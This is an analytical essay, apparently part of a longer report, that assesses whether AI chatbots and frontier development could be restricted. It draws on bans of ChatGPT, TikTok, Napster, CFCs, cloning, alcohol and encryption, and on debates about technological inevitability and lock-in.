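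The posts are evidence that some people evaded the block. In 14 of them, people said they were bypassing it, and 17 gave others instructions. The posts don't show how common evasion was, because people who accepted the block and waited had little reason to post about it. Bolici and colleagues concluded only that the ban was "potentially" ineffective, and they judged it by whether people stopped using ChatGPT. But the authority had asked OpenAI for changes, and users' posts provide no evidence about those.

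### Use where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT

Evasion looks much more common in a study of scientists. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries, and China also restricts it. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) asked whether scientists in such countries use it less. They had no usage records, so they inferred use from wording. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". Then they ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before peer review.

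By August 2023 the classifier flagged 22.29% of preprints from China and 11.07% of those from countries where ChatGPT was allowed. China's first big legal chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, cannot explain the difference, because it opened to the general public only at the end of that month. Higher demand might explain it, since scientists who are not native speakers of English have more to gain from a tool that polishes English. They might have used it even more without the restrictions. To test whether demand explained the difference, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about two percentage points higher where ChatGPT was prohibited.

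There was no gap in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, but this is weak evidence either way. The classifier flagged only slightly more abstracts in those weeks than before the release, which means that almost nobody anywhere was using ChatGPT for abstracts.

These results are strong evidence that geographical blocks don't stop determined professionals. They are weaker evidence of how much a block reduces use, because the study measures only whether a paper's abstract shows signs of ChatGPT, and one session is enough to polish an abstract. A chemist who goes to some trouble to reach ChatGPT four times a year looks the same in the data as one who has it open all day. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that scientists may be unusually skilled or motivated, and that scientists in countries where ChatGPT is permitted may use it for tasks that leave no trace in an abstract. The case also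 differs from the one in premise 2, because China's scientists had not lost a service they were already free to use.

Most people may not bother to evade a block. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a field experiment by Chen and Yang (2019), who gave Chinese internet users access to circumvention tools. The users sought out less-censored information only when the researchers also encouraged them to. A block can therefore keep out many people who could evade it but don't care enough to.

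### New York City's schools

New York City's education department, which runs the largest school district in the United States, with about 900,000 pupils, blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks in January 2023. It was worried about cheating and wrong answers. Individual schools could ask for access. In May the chancellor, David Banks, dropped the block and promised teachers resources for using AI in class. He said the first reaction had overlooked the technology's potential.

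The department's authority ended at its own network, so pupils could still use ChatGPT on their own phones and at home without evading the block. At most, the block could have kept the chatbot off school computers during lessons. The department dropped it because it had changed its mind about AI in teaching, and nobody had tried anything stricter. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot be banned, although people often cite it that way. It does illustrate how quickly an institution can lose interest in a ban that covers only a small part of the use it targets.

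### Bans on services with millions of users

Companies and governments have closed or limited services with far more users than ChatGPT had in Italy. The table gives four cases.

| Case | Users at the time | Who carried it out | Evasion | What people used instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napster, 2001 | about 26 million a month at its peak | Napster, under a court order | impossible once the servers closed | other file-sharing programs, later paid services |
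| TikTok in India, 2020 | about 200 million | TikTok, app stores and internet providers | no reliable count | Instagram Reels, YouTube Shorts, Indian apps |
| TikTok in the United States, 2025 | 170 million, by TikTok's count | TikTok, app stores and hosting companies, briefly | little need for it | TikTok again, within a day |
| Social media for under-16s in Australia, from December 2025 | most older children | the platforms, under a regulator | account removals do not measure it | services outside the ban, or use without an account |

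Napster let people copy music from one another's computers, and it kept a central index of who had which song. Record companies sued it in 1999 for helping users infringe copyright, and an appeals court largely sided with them in February 2001. That July the service went offline to install filters. A judge told it to stay offline until the filters worked perfectly, and the free version never came back. Its tens of millions of users could not keep using it because it did not work without the central index.

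Napster's users could, however, go elsewhere. Kazaa and other successors had no central index like Napster's, so no single court order could shut them down as one had shut down Napster, and unlicensed copying continued for years. Bao and colleagues mention research suggesting that bans seldom eliminate digital piracy but may add enough trouble to deter casual users.

India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on 29 June 2020, two weeks after twenty Indian soldiers died in a border clash with China. The government cited national security. Within days, app stores removed TikTok, internet providers blocked it and the company shut out Indian users. Around 200 million people in India had used the app, several times as many as used ChatGPT worldwide in its first full month. The government made the ban permanent in January 2021.

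Instagram introduced its short-video feature, Reels, in India nine days after the TikTok ban, and YouTube followed with Shorts that September. People also had less reason to evade the ban because they would have found few Indian friends on TikTok and, if they made videos, almost no Indian audience. A chatbot is useful even if a user's friends aren't on it, so people have more reason to evade a block on it.

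The United States did not enforce its law against TikTok, although the government had a stronger legal position than most. Congress passed the law in April 2024. It required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell the American business by 19 January 2025, after which app stores and hosting companies would face heavy penalties for supporting the app. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously two days before the deadline. TikTok shut down its US service late on 18 January and restored it the next day, after President-elect Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. He then postponed enforcement repeatedly until a group of mostly American investors took over the US business in January 2026.

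This law worked for about fourteen hours, and app stores kept TikTok out for nearly a month, because the companies feared the penalties. The ban ended because the president chose not to enforce the law, not because users evaded it. By the three tests of what is realistic, the law was enforceable, and Congress had shown that it was attainable, but it was not durable. The threat behind it still led to a change of ownership a year late, which was much of what Congress had asked for.

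Australia's law is the closest to a restriction in the sense used here. Since 10 December 2025, platforms including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can seek fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars from companies that fail to do so, but children and parents face no penalty.

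In January 2026 the regulator reported that the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first weeks, nearly two for each of Australia's roughly 2.5 million children aged 8 to 15. This is strong evidence that the companies acted, but poor evidence of how many children stopped using social media, since one child may have had five accounts, and another may have passed for 16 or opened a new account the next day. Surveys of children and parents would be a better measure than the companies' own counts.

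### What decides the outcome

Some people evaded or could have evaded nearly all of these measures, but most still had a substantial effect. Italy lifted its order because OpenAI had complied, New York reversed its decision, and the American president declined to enforce the law, so evasion by users didn't end any of the measures. Three other differences between the cases explain the results better than the number of users does.

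A ban is far easier to enforce when one company controls access to the service and will obey an order. OpenAI, Napster and TikTok each closed a service to millions of people at once, and officials did not have to deal with individual users. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, faced a harder case in 2025, when it limited the processing of Italians' data by the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, a chatbot that had gained millions of downloads in a few days (Garante, 2026). The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Enforcing an order against such a company depends on app stores and internet providers.

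Close substitutes make it easier to ban a product but harder to ban an activity. Indians gave up TikTok easily because they could watch short videos elsewhere, and this suited a government that objected to the app's Chinese owner. Napster's users could also switch to other services, so they could continue the copying that record companies objected to. If a country blocked ChatGPT alone in late 2026, the block would probably hold because most users would move to Google's or Meta's chatbot within days, but people would use AI about as much as before. If the country blocked every chatbot, users would have the strongest reason to evade the ban because they would have no legal alternative. Some could also run open-weight models on their own computers, where there would be no company for the government to order to cut them off.

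Whether a restriction succeeds also depends on whether it aims to end use or reduce it. Australia's law can achieve much of its purpose even if a quarter of under-16s keep their accounts. A government that considered even one conversation with a chatbot intolerable would fail with the same level of compliance. The Garante could succeed without Italians giving up ChatGPT, as long as OpenAI wanted its Italian users back. The more people use a service, the more the company has to lose by keeping it closed.

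Premise 2 is therefore right about the most extreme form of withdrawal. If a democracy tried to end all use of AI chatbots today, many people would evade the ban, and Bao and colleagues' study of scientists suggests that those with the most to gain would be the hardest to stop. For milder measures, the premise is wrong to treat the existence of evasion as failure. It applies even less to limits on development, which would bind a handful of companies rather than a billion users. Such a limit would need far fewer violations than Australia's has, because one developer who ignored it could produce the model that everyone else had agreed not to build.

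## Technologies that were restricted, and the claim that useful ones never are

People called other technologies unstoppable before AI. According to Premise 4 of the objection to restricting AI, governments cannot keep a technology from advancing if they cannot withdraw it. The general form of this claim is technological determinism, which can be checked against several centuries of attempted restrictions. Some of those restrictions worked, and determinists and their critics mostly agree on which ones but disagree about why.

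### The determinist case

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the most forceful recent version of the claim that useful technologies are never restricted, in *The future of AI is already written*. They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, and that bans can only delay this. Their argument needs an answer, even though they have a commercial interest in persuading engineers that nobody can change the outcome. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy, and the essay closes with a job advertisement.

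Barnett and colleagues begin with simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Barnett and colleagues infer that an invention follows soon after its prerequisites, whoever makes it. They say the same of AI, since enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020 and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

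Barnett and colleagues also argue that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, which leaves societies little freedom in what they invent. Their evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farming, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

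The last step in their argument is that efforts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick, overwhelming economic or military advantage and nothing else works about as well. Their main example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite international efforts to limit them. They also cite the censorship of the printing press by Catholic monarchies, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and American controls on encryption. They think advanced AI would meet both conditions because it could raise productivity in almost every kind of work, and a country that did without it would soon fall far behind.

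Barnett and colleagues address two apparent counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say countries were able to restrict nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams supply electricity about as well for nearly the same price. They concede that cloning "appears to be a genuine counterexample", but argue that it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage, and that it became feasible only about a generation ago.

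The first two steps support less than they seem to. Simultaneous invention is good evidence that it rarely matters if one inventor abstains. But no law forbade Hall or Héroult to smelt aluminium, so their case is not evidence about a law that binds every inventor at once. Societies that converge over 10,000 years can still reach the same technology many centuries apart, whereas the dispute about AI is over years or decades. *Technocalvinism*, a reply to Mechanize by Drago, the cofounder of another start-up, gives the example of the wheel. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport. Some historians attribute this to a lack of suitable draught animals, but Drago answers that handcarts and wheelbarrows need none. On either view, a useful and familiar invention went largely unused for a very long time.

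So the argument depends on the third step, and two of the three authors had earlier been more cautious about it. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times faster. They judged it "unlikely" that regulation would block such growth, but did not rule it out. They thought the amount of computing behind advanced AI had made regulation more plausible than it looked ten years earlier, and that limits on the very largest training runs should be enforceable "for some time". But they doubted that such limits could last for decades, since better algorithms and cheaper chips would steadily reduce the computing a developer needs. This is a better argument than the 2025 essay's image of a stream that always reaches the valley floor, because researchers can measure the mechanism it relies on.

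### The case that restraint is ordinary

Katja Grace, who cofounded the research group AI Impacts, thinks determinists underestimate how often people restrain technologies. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that people have pursued much more slowly than they could have because of concerns about safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She writes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

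Small obstacles can also delay technologies that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the discovery into a drug until 1939. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are "feebler than commonly thought". She also argues that restraint does not require a world government. Many countries discourage human cloning without coordinating, because people in each country find it repugnant or too risky.

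The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) that we probably underestimate how often restraint has succeeded, because weapons that arms control failed to stop are more visible than weapons that nobody built. When people do remember an abandoned project, they tend to assume that it could never have worked. Maas's examples include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they gave up. While his full survey was still in progress, he described it as having "about 160 candidate cases".

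AI research has a similar gap. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) notes that work on abandoned AI systems has mostly covered systems that caused or threatened harm after release. Decisions never to build a system have received much less attention.

One objection is that many of these projects died because they were expensive or didn't work. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to American buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, found this deeply implausible because batteries were poor until very recently. Their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020. Maas accepts that some projects ended because their sponsors thought them unworkable or too costly, and that many of his cases need further study. An abandoned project is evidence of restraint only if its sponsors expected it to be worthwhile and stopped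 anyway. The 160 cases surely include some that fail this test and omit real cases of restraint that left no record. Nobody has measured either error, so the total is a poor guide to how often restraint succeeds.

A smaller set of cases is more useful because their value has been estimated. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* summarises three studies by Jeffrey Heninger, on nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials. Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for instance by releasing particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Such trials might have brought COVID-19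 vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had already approved several vaccines.

These sums are speculative. The group also points out that much of the value would have gone to the public, so it is unclear how strongly any one company or government was tempted. AI is different because its developers can charge for it.

### Before and after wide use

If premise 4 were true, wide use should separate the failures from the successes. The best-known cases don't divide that way.

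| Technology | In wide use at the time? | Main restriction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | no | scientists' moratorium of 1974, US guidelines from 1976 | a short delay, then a large industry |
| Human cloning | no | funding limits and national bans from 1997 | no verified birth |
| CFCs | yes | a treaty of 1987, later tightened | almost complete phase-out |
| Leaded petrol | yes | national limits from the 1970s | no legal sales for cars anywhere since 2021 |
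| Alcohol in the United States | yes | constitutional ban, 1920 to 1933 | less drinking, then repeal |
| Nuclear power | yes | bans in some countries, costly rules in others | slower growth, with large differences between countries |

Human cloning is the clearest case of a failed prediction. In early 1997 scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, and President Bill Clinton barred federal funding for cloning humans. Karpf, a scholar of politics and technology, reviewed what *WIRED* magazine published about human cloning in the five years that followed. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed wrote there that cloning was inevitable and that if he didn't do it, someone else would. A cover story in February 2001 predicted a human clone within twelve months. The head of one biotechnology company told the magazine that it was "too bloody easy", so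 someone had surely done it already.

Almost thirty years after Dolly the sheep was cloned, nobody has produced a verified human clone. Karpf argues that this is because science depends on laboratories, grants and colleagues. Producing Dolly took 277 attempts, and a team that tried the same with humans would have had to deceive its own university for years, with every member risking dismissal. Karpf somewhat underrates what a lone rule-breaker can do. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. China imprisoned him, and no embryo-editing industry followed.

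However, cloning is weak evidence about technologies that many people want. Karpf thinks the arguments for cloning whole humans were never compelling, and Barnett and colleagues think the advantage would arrive too slowly to matter, so both sides agree that demand was weak. The case refutes the claim that someone will do whatever scientists can do, but it does not refute the narrower claim that this holds for technologies with a quick and overwhelming payoff.

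Recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another, did have large commercial value. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend certain experiments until they understood the dangers. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the moratorium with safety rules, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued binding guidelines for the research it funded. It relaxed them within a few years as the feared accidents did not occur, and by 1982 patients could buy insulin made by genetically modified bacteria. The scientists had paused for months and then worked under restrictions, so a determinist can accept the case as a delay. The case is stronger evidence that a small research community can pause briefly than that anyone can stop its work permanently.

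CFCs are the best evidence that a technology can be restricted after it is widely used. They were used worldwide in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam, and industry made about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s. Chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, which at first required industrial countries only to halve their use by the end of the 1990s. They then tightened it twice, requiring industrial countries to stop production almost entirely by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

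The results are unusually easy to measure. In January 2023 a scientific panel backed by the United Nations reported that countries had phased out nearly 99% of the substances the treaty bans. It expected the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 state by about 2040. In the one serious breach, emissions of one CFC began to rise again around 2012. Scientists sampled the air and traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell back within a few years.

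Owners could keep their refrigerators because manufacturers switched to other coolants. DuPont, the largest producer, largely shelved its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation looked likely again. This timing matters for the determinist argument because it shows that good substitutes were partly a result of the restriction.

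Leaded petrol followed the same course more slowly. The United States began to cut the lead content in the 1970s, and between the late 1970s and about 1990 the average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%. Some of this drop came from removing lead solder from food cans. Refiners had other ways to stop engines knocking, at a modest cost. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, almost a century after drivers first bought it.

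Of these restrictions, the US ban on alcohol is the one that failed. From January 1920 the Constitution banned making, selling and transporting alcohol, though not drinking it. Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so in 1991 the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated consumption using deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness and similar figures. They found that drinking fell at first to about 30% of its level before the ban, then rose within several years to 60–70%. The states repealed the ban in December 1933. Consumption hardly changed immediately after repeal and took about another decade to return to its old level.

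Prohibition thus reduced drinking by roughly a third even in its weakest years. It failed because it did not last and because it gave criminals a large trade, while most drinkers had never accepted its purpose. The supply of alcohol was also much harder to control than that of CFCs, which took a chemical plant to make. Anyone could make alcohol at home with sugar and yeast, and no legal drink was a satisfactory replacement.

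Nuclear power was somewhere in between. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight raised the cost of building plants in the United States about tenfold, and Italy banned nuclear power, while France went on building. Before about 1970, each doubling of total capacity cut the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction, as usually happens with new technologies. Once regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, and costs stopped falling in this way. Limits on deployment thus slowed the development of a technology already in use, contrary to the assumption in Premise 4 that such a technology will keep advancing.

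Lasting restrictions seldom eliminate a technology entirely. Maastricht University's *Pulling the plug on a technology* describes how public outcry led the US government to cut its funding for cloud seeding, a method of making rain, to barely a million dollars a year by 2000. Small projects to prevent droughts continued, but they did not conflict with the government's aim of ending a large programme. A similar partial restriction on AI would be enough if the danger grows with the amount of use, but not if a single powerful system could cause a catastrophe. AI Impacts also stresses this difference.

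### Encryption, the closest software case

Physical goods are an imperfect guide to software, which people can copy at almost no cost. The closest precedent is the American attempt to control strong encryption, which advocates on both sides cite. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty on superintelligence, treat it as a precedent for controlling research because US munitions rules held back private cryptography until 1996. Barnett and colleagues consider it a failure that collapsed within five years.

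During the Cold War the US government classed encryption as a weapon, and companies needed a licence to export it. The controls worked reasonably well while the main customers were armies, banks and a few large manufacturers, even though academics began publishing the key ideas of modern cryptography in 1976. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters also exported the program as a printed book, which the rules did not cover, and volunteers overseas scanned the pages back into a computer.

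In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper Chip, which encrypted telephone calls but let officials keep access to the keys. Almost nobody outside government bought it. Clinton moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996, and in January 2000 his administration lifted most of the remaining limits on exports.

The controls did affect ordinary users for a time. American companies shipped deliberately weakened versions of their browsers to other countries, and in 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak encryption, which attackers could exploit. Strong encryption reached the people who cared about it, but often not those who used whatever came with their computer. The same happened when governments blocked online services.

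The relevance of the PGP case to AI depends on which part of AI a government wants to control. An open-weight model is a file, and once a developer has published it, governments have about as little chance of recalling it as they had of recalling PGP. The same is true of published algorithms, which is a problem for the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, because it would also prohibit some research. The comparison is weaker for training a frontier model. Zimmermann wrote PGP largely by himself on ordinary computers. Nobody can train a frontier model that way, because it takes thousands of specialised chips, which can't be sent electronically like a file.

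### Whether any success could count against the thesis

Drago's most serious charge is that the determinist position is unfalsifiable. If people hold a technology back, determinists can always say that it wasn't decisively useful, which makes their claim that decisively useful technologies always arrive true by definition.

Barnett and colleagues state their thesis in terms of conditions (a quick and overwhelming advantage, no close substitute) that an observer could check before knowing how a restriction turned out, so as worded it is not circular. But they apply it in a way that makes it hard to think of a restriction that could count as a success. They reply that nuclear power had substitutes, that cloning's benefits would come too slowly, and that any other success might turn out to be only a delay.

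The reply about delay is the easiest to fix, by adding a time frame. Borretti (2026) points out in *On Inevitability* that almost anything will happen over an unlimited future, so a claim of inevitability means little without a number of years. Saying that superintelligence is inevitable within ten years is a real prediction, but saying only that it will arrive eventually is compatible with a two-century ban, which most supporters of a ban would consider a triumph.

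The reply about substitutes also has to specify when they were available. CFCs had close substitutes if we count the coolants that DuPont developed under threat of regulation, but the ones manufacturers could buy in 1985 were much poorer, and the treaty succeeded anyway. Drago similarly points out that solar and wind power were uncompetitive for decades and became good substitutes for coal because governments subsidised them. If we count substitutes that were invented because of a restriction, successful restrictions will tend not to qualify as counterexamples to the thesis.

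Challenge trials may be the closest to a fair counterexample. The advantage was immediate, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* values it at $1–10 trillion and at least 100,000 lives, although the group's other article gives only "billions or trillions". Ethical rules still prevailed in many countries, without a treaty. A determinist could reasonably answer that ordinary trials were a substitute and only a month or so slower, but would then be conceding that people will sometimes give up a very large benefit to avoid doing something they consider wrong.

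Nuclear weapons, the determinists' own best example, give a different answer depending on the level at which one looks. Sweden and Switzerland both explored building a bomb and gave it up, as did most states that considered one. For the world as a whole, prevention had failed by 1945, because a single successful country is enough. Barnett and colleagues move between the two levels. They say that any nation without AI will fall behind, which is a claim about what each country will choose, and most countries that considered the bomb chose to do without it. (A determinist might add that American protection was Sweden's substitute.)

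The examples of failure are also weaker evidence about AI development because printing presses, spinning machines and encryption programs already existed when the authorities tried to stop them from spreading. British law banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery, but smugglers took both machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, as Erdil and Besiroglu recount. Britain never tried to stop its own engineers from inventing a better loom. These cases support the view that governments struggle to contain technology people already have, but they don't test whether governments could cap systems that nobody has built.

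The remaining argument is a forecast from incentives, and it deserves some weight. Erdil and Besiroglu admit that the historical record on technologies that could multiply output tenfold is sparse, because there have been few or none. That lack of precedent weakens both their forecast and the case for prohibition. None of the restrictions described here held back a technology with AI's commercial appeal for decades, and a supporter of prohibition has to explain why AI would be the first.

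### What AI has in common with each group

Today's chatbots resemble alcohol more than CFCs. Many people like them, nothing else does quite the same job, and people can run open-weight models at home. People with CFC refrigerators wanted cold food and didn't care which gas kept it cold. A ban on chatbots would take away what people want. Judging by Prohibition, it would probably reduce use considerably but wouldn't last.

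Future frontier models are closer to cloning and recombinant DNA in that nobody depends on them yet. Their supply is closer to that of CFCs, because only a few organisations can afford to produce them. Borretti asks how something inevitable can be so centralised, and counts two frontier companies. That count leaves out Google, but even a generous list would include only a few companies.

AI differs in serious ways from the technologies that were restricted, and defenders of restraint have described these differences well. Maas observes that states and companies found it easier to drop projects that had a long and uncertain path to completion, no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, or a hostile public. These features are weaker or absent in AI, where developers can earn money from each new model while building the next. AI Impacts adds that anyone can recognise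 a half-built nuclear plant, but a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine. A research topic is also harder to make taboo once thousands of people have built careers on it.

Whether there would be adequate substitutes is the most open question. Drago hopes that AI tools that assist workers could compete with systems that replace them, and thinks they would need early investment, as solar power did. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to win in the long run because it removes the limits that human workers impose. If frontier training were limited, people could still use the models they already have, a substitute the debate tends to overlook. Those models would serve someone who wants help with a letter, but would be a poor substitute for a government that wants a military lead or an investor who has paid for something better.

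### Belief in inevitability as a cause

Sam Altman told the *New York Times* in 2019 that “technology happens because it is possible,” a remark the newsletter Obsolete treats as a Silicon Valley creed. Some scholars argue that such statements help bring about what they predict. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the claim of inevitability to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be the first to create superintelligent machines. A company that believes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses humans across many tasks, is certain to arrive has a strong reason to get there before its rivals, and its spending gives them a reason to hurry. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

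Describing AI as inevitable can also hide the people making the decisions. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses a 2024 essay in which Altman called the arrival of AI perhaps the most consequential "fact" in history so far. Calling it a fact, rather than a decision or an investment, leaves out the people who could have chosen otherwise.

Legislators may come to believe that AI's development is inevitable and stop looking for alternatives. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines testimony at six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, told the senators that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker used the same image. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he didn't think a pause was going to happen. Leach concludes that Blumenthal ruled out any law that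 would slow AI because he saw its development as inevitable.

The transcripts are good evidence of what senators said, but not of what caused their views. Blumenthal gave his own reason, that the industry was in a gold rush with few rules, and he may have been right. Despite his doubts about a pause, he and the Republican senator Josh Hawley proposed a binding restriction in September 2023, a licensing system for advanced AI models. Leach also finds it contradictory that industry witnesses called AI unstoppable while warning that heavy regulation would stunt it. The two claims are consistent if the witnesses meant that regulation would hold back American companies while others carried on.

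Believing that a technology is inevitable is also not enough to make it happen. Scientists and journalists said for years that human cloning was inevitable, and seemed to believe it, but it didn't happen because few people wanted to pay for it and most institutions refused to allow it. AI companies have paying customers, who would still want better models even if every executive came to doubt that AGI was certain. Giving up that belief would remove one motive for racing but leave the commercial ones.

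The belief that useful technologies are never restricted probably does more damage by discouraging governments from preparing. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that without deliberate action, states could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they had to. Small countries are acquiring AI chips quickly, and companies are racing to automate AI research, which could put the work beyond the reach of rules written for human researchers. Nobody knows how far these trends can go before restraint becomes impossible. But a government that already considers it impossible has little reason to track the chips or build the expertise that a later limit would need, and a long enough delay may make restraint impossible in fact.

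## How wide use makes restriction harder, and what users and voters want

Premise 3 of the objection to restricting AI is that users and investors will block restriction politically. The argument about users is that people arrange their work and habits around a technology, so the longer they have it, the more they lose if a government takes it away. Scholars made versions of this argument decades before ChatGPT. If it applies to AI, users should by now value their chatbots highly, which economists have tried to measure, and voters should resist limits, which pollsters have asked about.

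### How technologies become hard to control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can change it cheaply but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. When people understood what exhaust fumes and traffic would do, they had already built towns around driving.

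Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help governments control technology, but he did not think control was hopeless. He advised them to deal with uncertainty by preferring technologies they could correct later and keeping alternatives available. People who cite him to show that it is too late to control AI leave out this half of his argument.

The American historian Thomas Hughes studied how electricity networks grew and said that they acquired "technological momentum". In a 1994 essay of that name, he attributed this momentum to engineers with specialised skills, organisations that exist to run the system, and equipment that has few other uses. He argued that society mostly shapes a system when it is young, but that the system shapes society more as it matures. His position lies between determinism, which holds that technology shapes society, and the view that society shapes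 technology throughout. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) describes the latter view as prevailing among specialists, although politicians and AI executives usually talk as if AI were beyond anyone's control.

Hughes thought momentum could be resisted. After the oil embargo of 1973, American drivers bought small imported cars, and Congress set pollution and fuel-economy standards that Detroit's manufacturers had opposed. Under this pressure, the manufacturers changed what they built. Americans kept driving, so the case is better evidence that a mature technology can be redirected than that it can be abolished.

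The economist W. Brian Arthur explained in a 1989 paper how a market can become locked in to one technology. His model assumes increasing returns, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to the next buyer as more people adopt it. Suppose half of all buyers value tool A at $10 and its rival, tool B, at $8, while the other half value them the other way around. Each person who buys a tool adds $1 to its value for later buyers, because more guides and add-ons become available for it.

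At first, everyone buys their favourite. But suppose more of A's fans happen to arrive early, and A leads by five buyers to two. The next fan of B gets $13 of value from A (8 + 5) and $12 from B (10 + 2), so they buy A, and so does everyone after them. A subsidy of just over $1 for B would have changed that buyer's mind. Once A has fifty buyers and B still has two, A is worth $58 to a fan of B and B is worth $12, so the subsidy would have to exceed $46. Arthur showed that a market can lock in to the worse of two technologies in this way.

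### Chatbots and built-in AI

Arthur's model doesn't fit competition between chatbots well, because a person can ask ChatGPT or Gemini the same question. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans who use AI tools use 2.6 of them on average. It found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude value AI. Saved conversations may make switching harder, but probably not by much.

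Arthur's model can apply to a ban on every chatbot only if work done without AI counts as the rival. Such work could lose value as AI spreads, for instance if schools stop teaching students to draft essays unaided or companies stop hiring people to take notes. This lock-in would take years, because most people who learned a skill before 2022 still have it.

Hughes's concept of momentum applies to AI that firms and public services have built into their systems. A hospital that redesigns its records, staffing and training around automatic transcription can probably change supplier after some testing, but it would have to hire people and retrain doctors to stop using automatic transcription altogether. The survey by Bick and colleagues suggests that few American employers had reorganised work this far by 2026. Most of the momentum has therefore yet to build up, so there is still time to follow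 Collingridge's advice to act before it does.

These mechanisms protect the tools people already have, not models that developers have yet to train. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, because AI companies put new models into the same product and their customers come to expect improvements. But missing an expected improvement harms a hospital much less than losing a system it relies on.

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not Matthew Barnett, who cofounded Mechanize) applies the argument to governments that might later want to restrain AI. He lists societal dependence as one way they could lose that option. As AI becomes part of the economy, the military and daily life, he argues, the most visible downsides of restraint will grow, even if the risks of continuing are larger. People may also come to support further development because AI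 helps with medical research or because they are attached to an AI companion. He rates societal dependence "difficult" to reverse, harder than the influence of AI companies ("reversible") but easier than algorithmic progress ("almost impossible").

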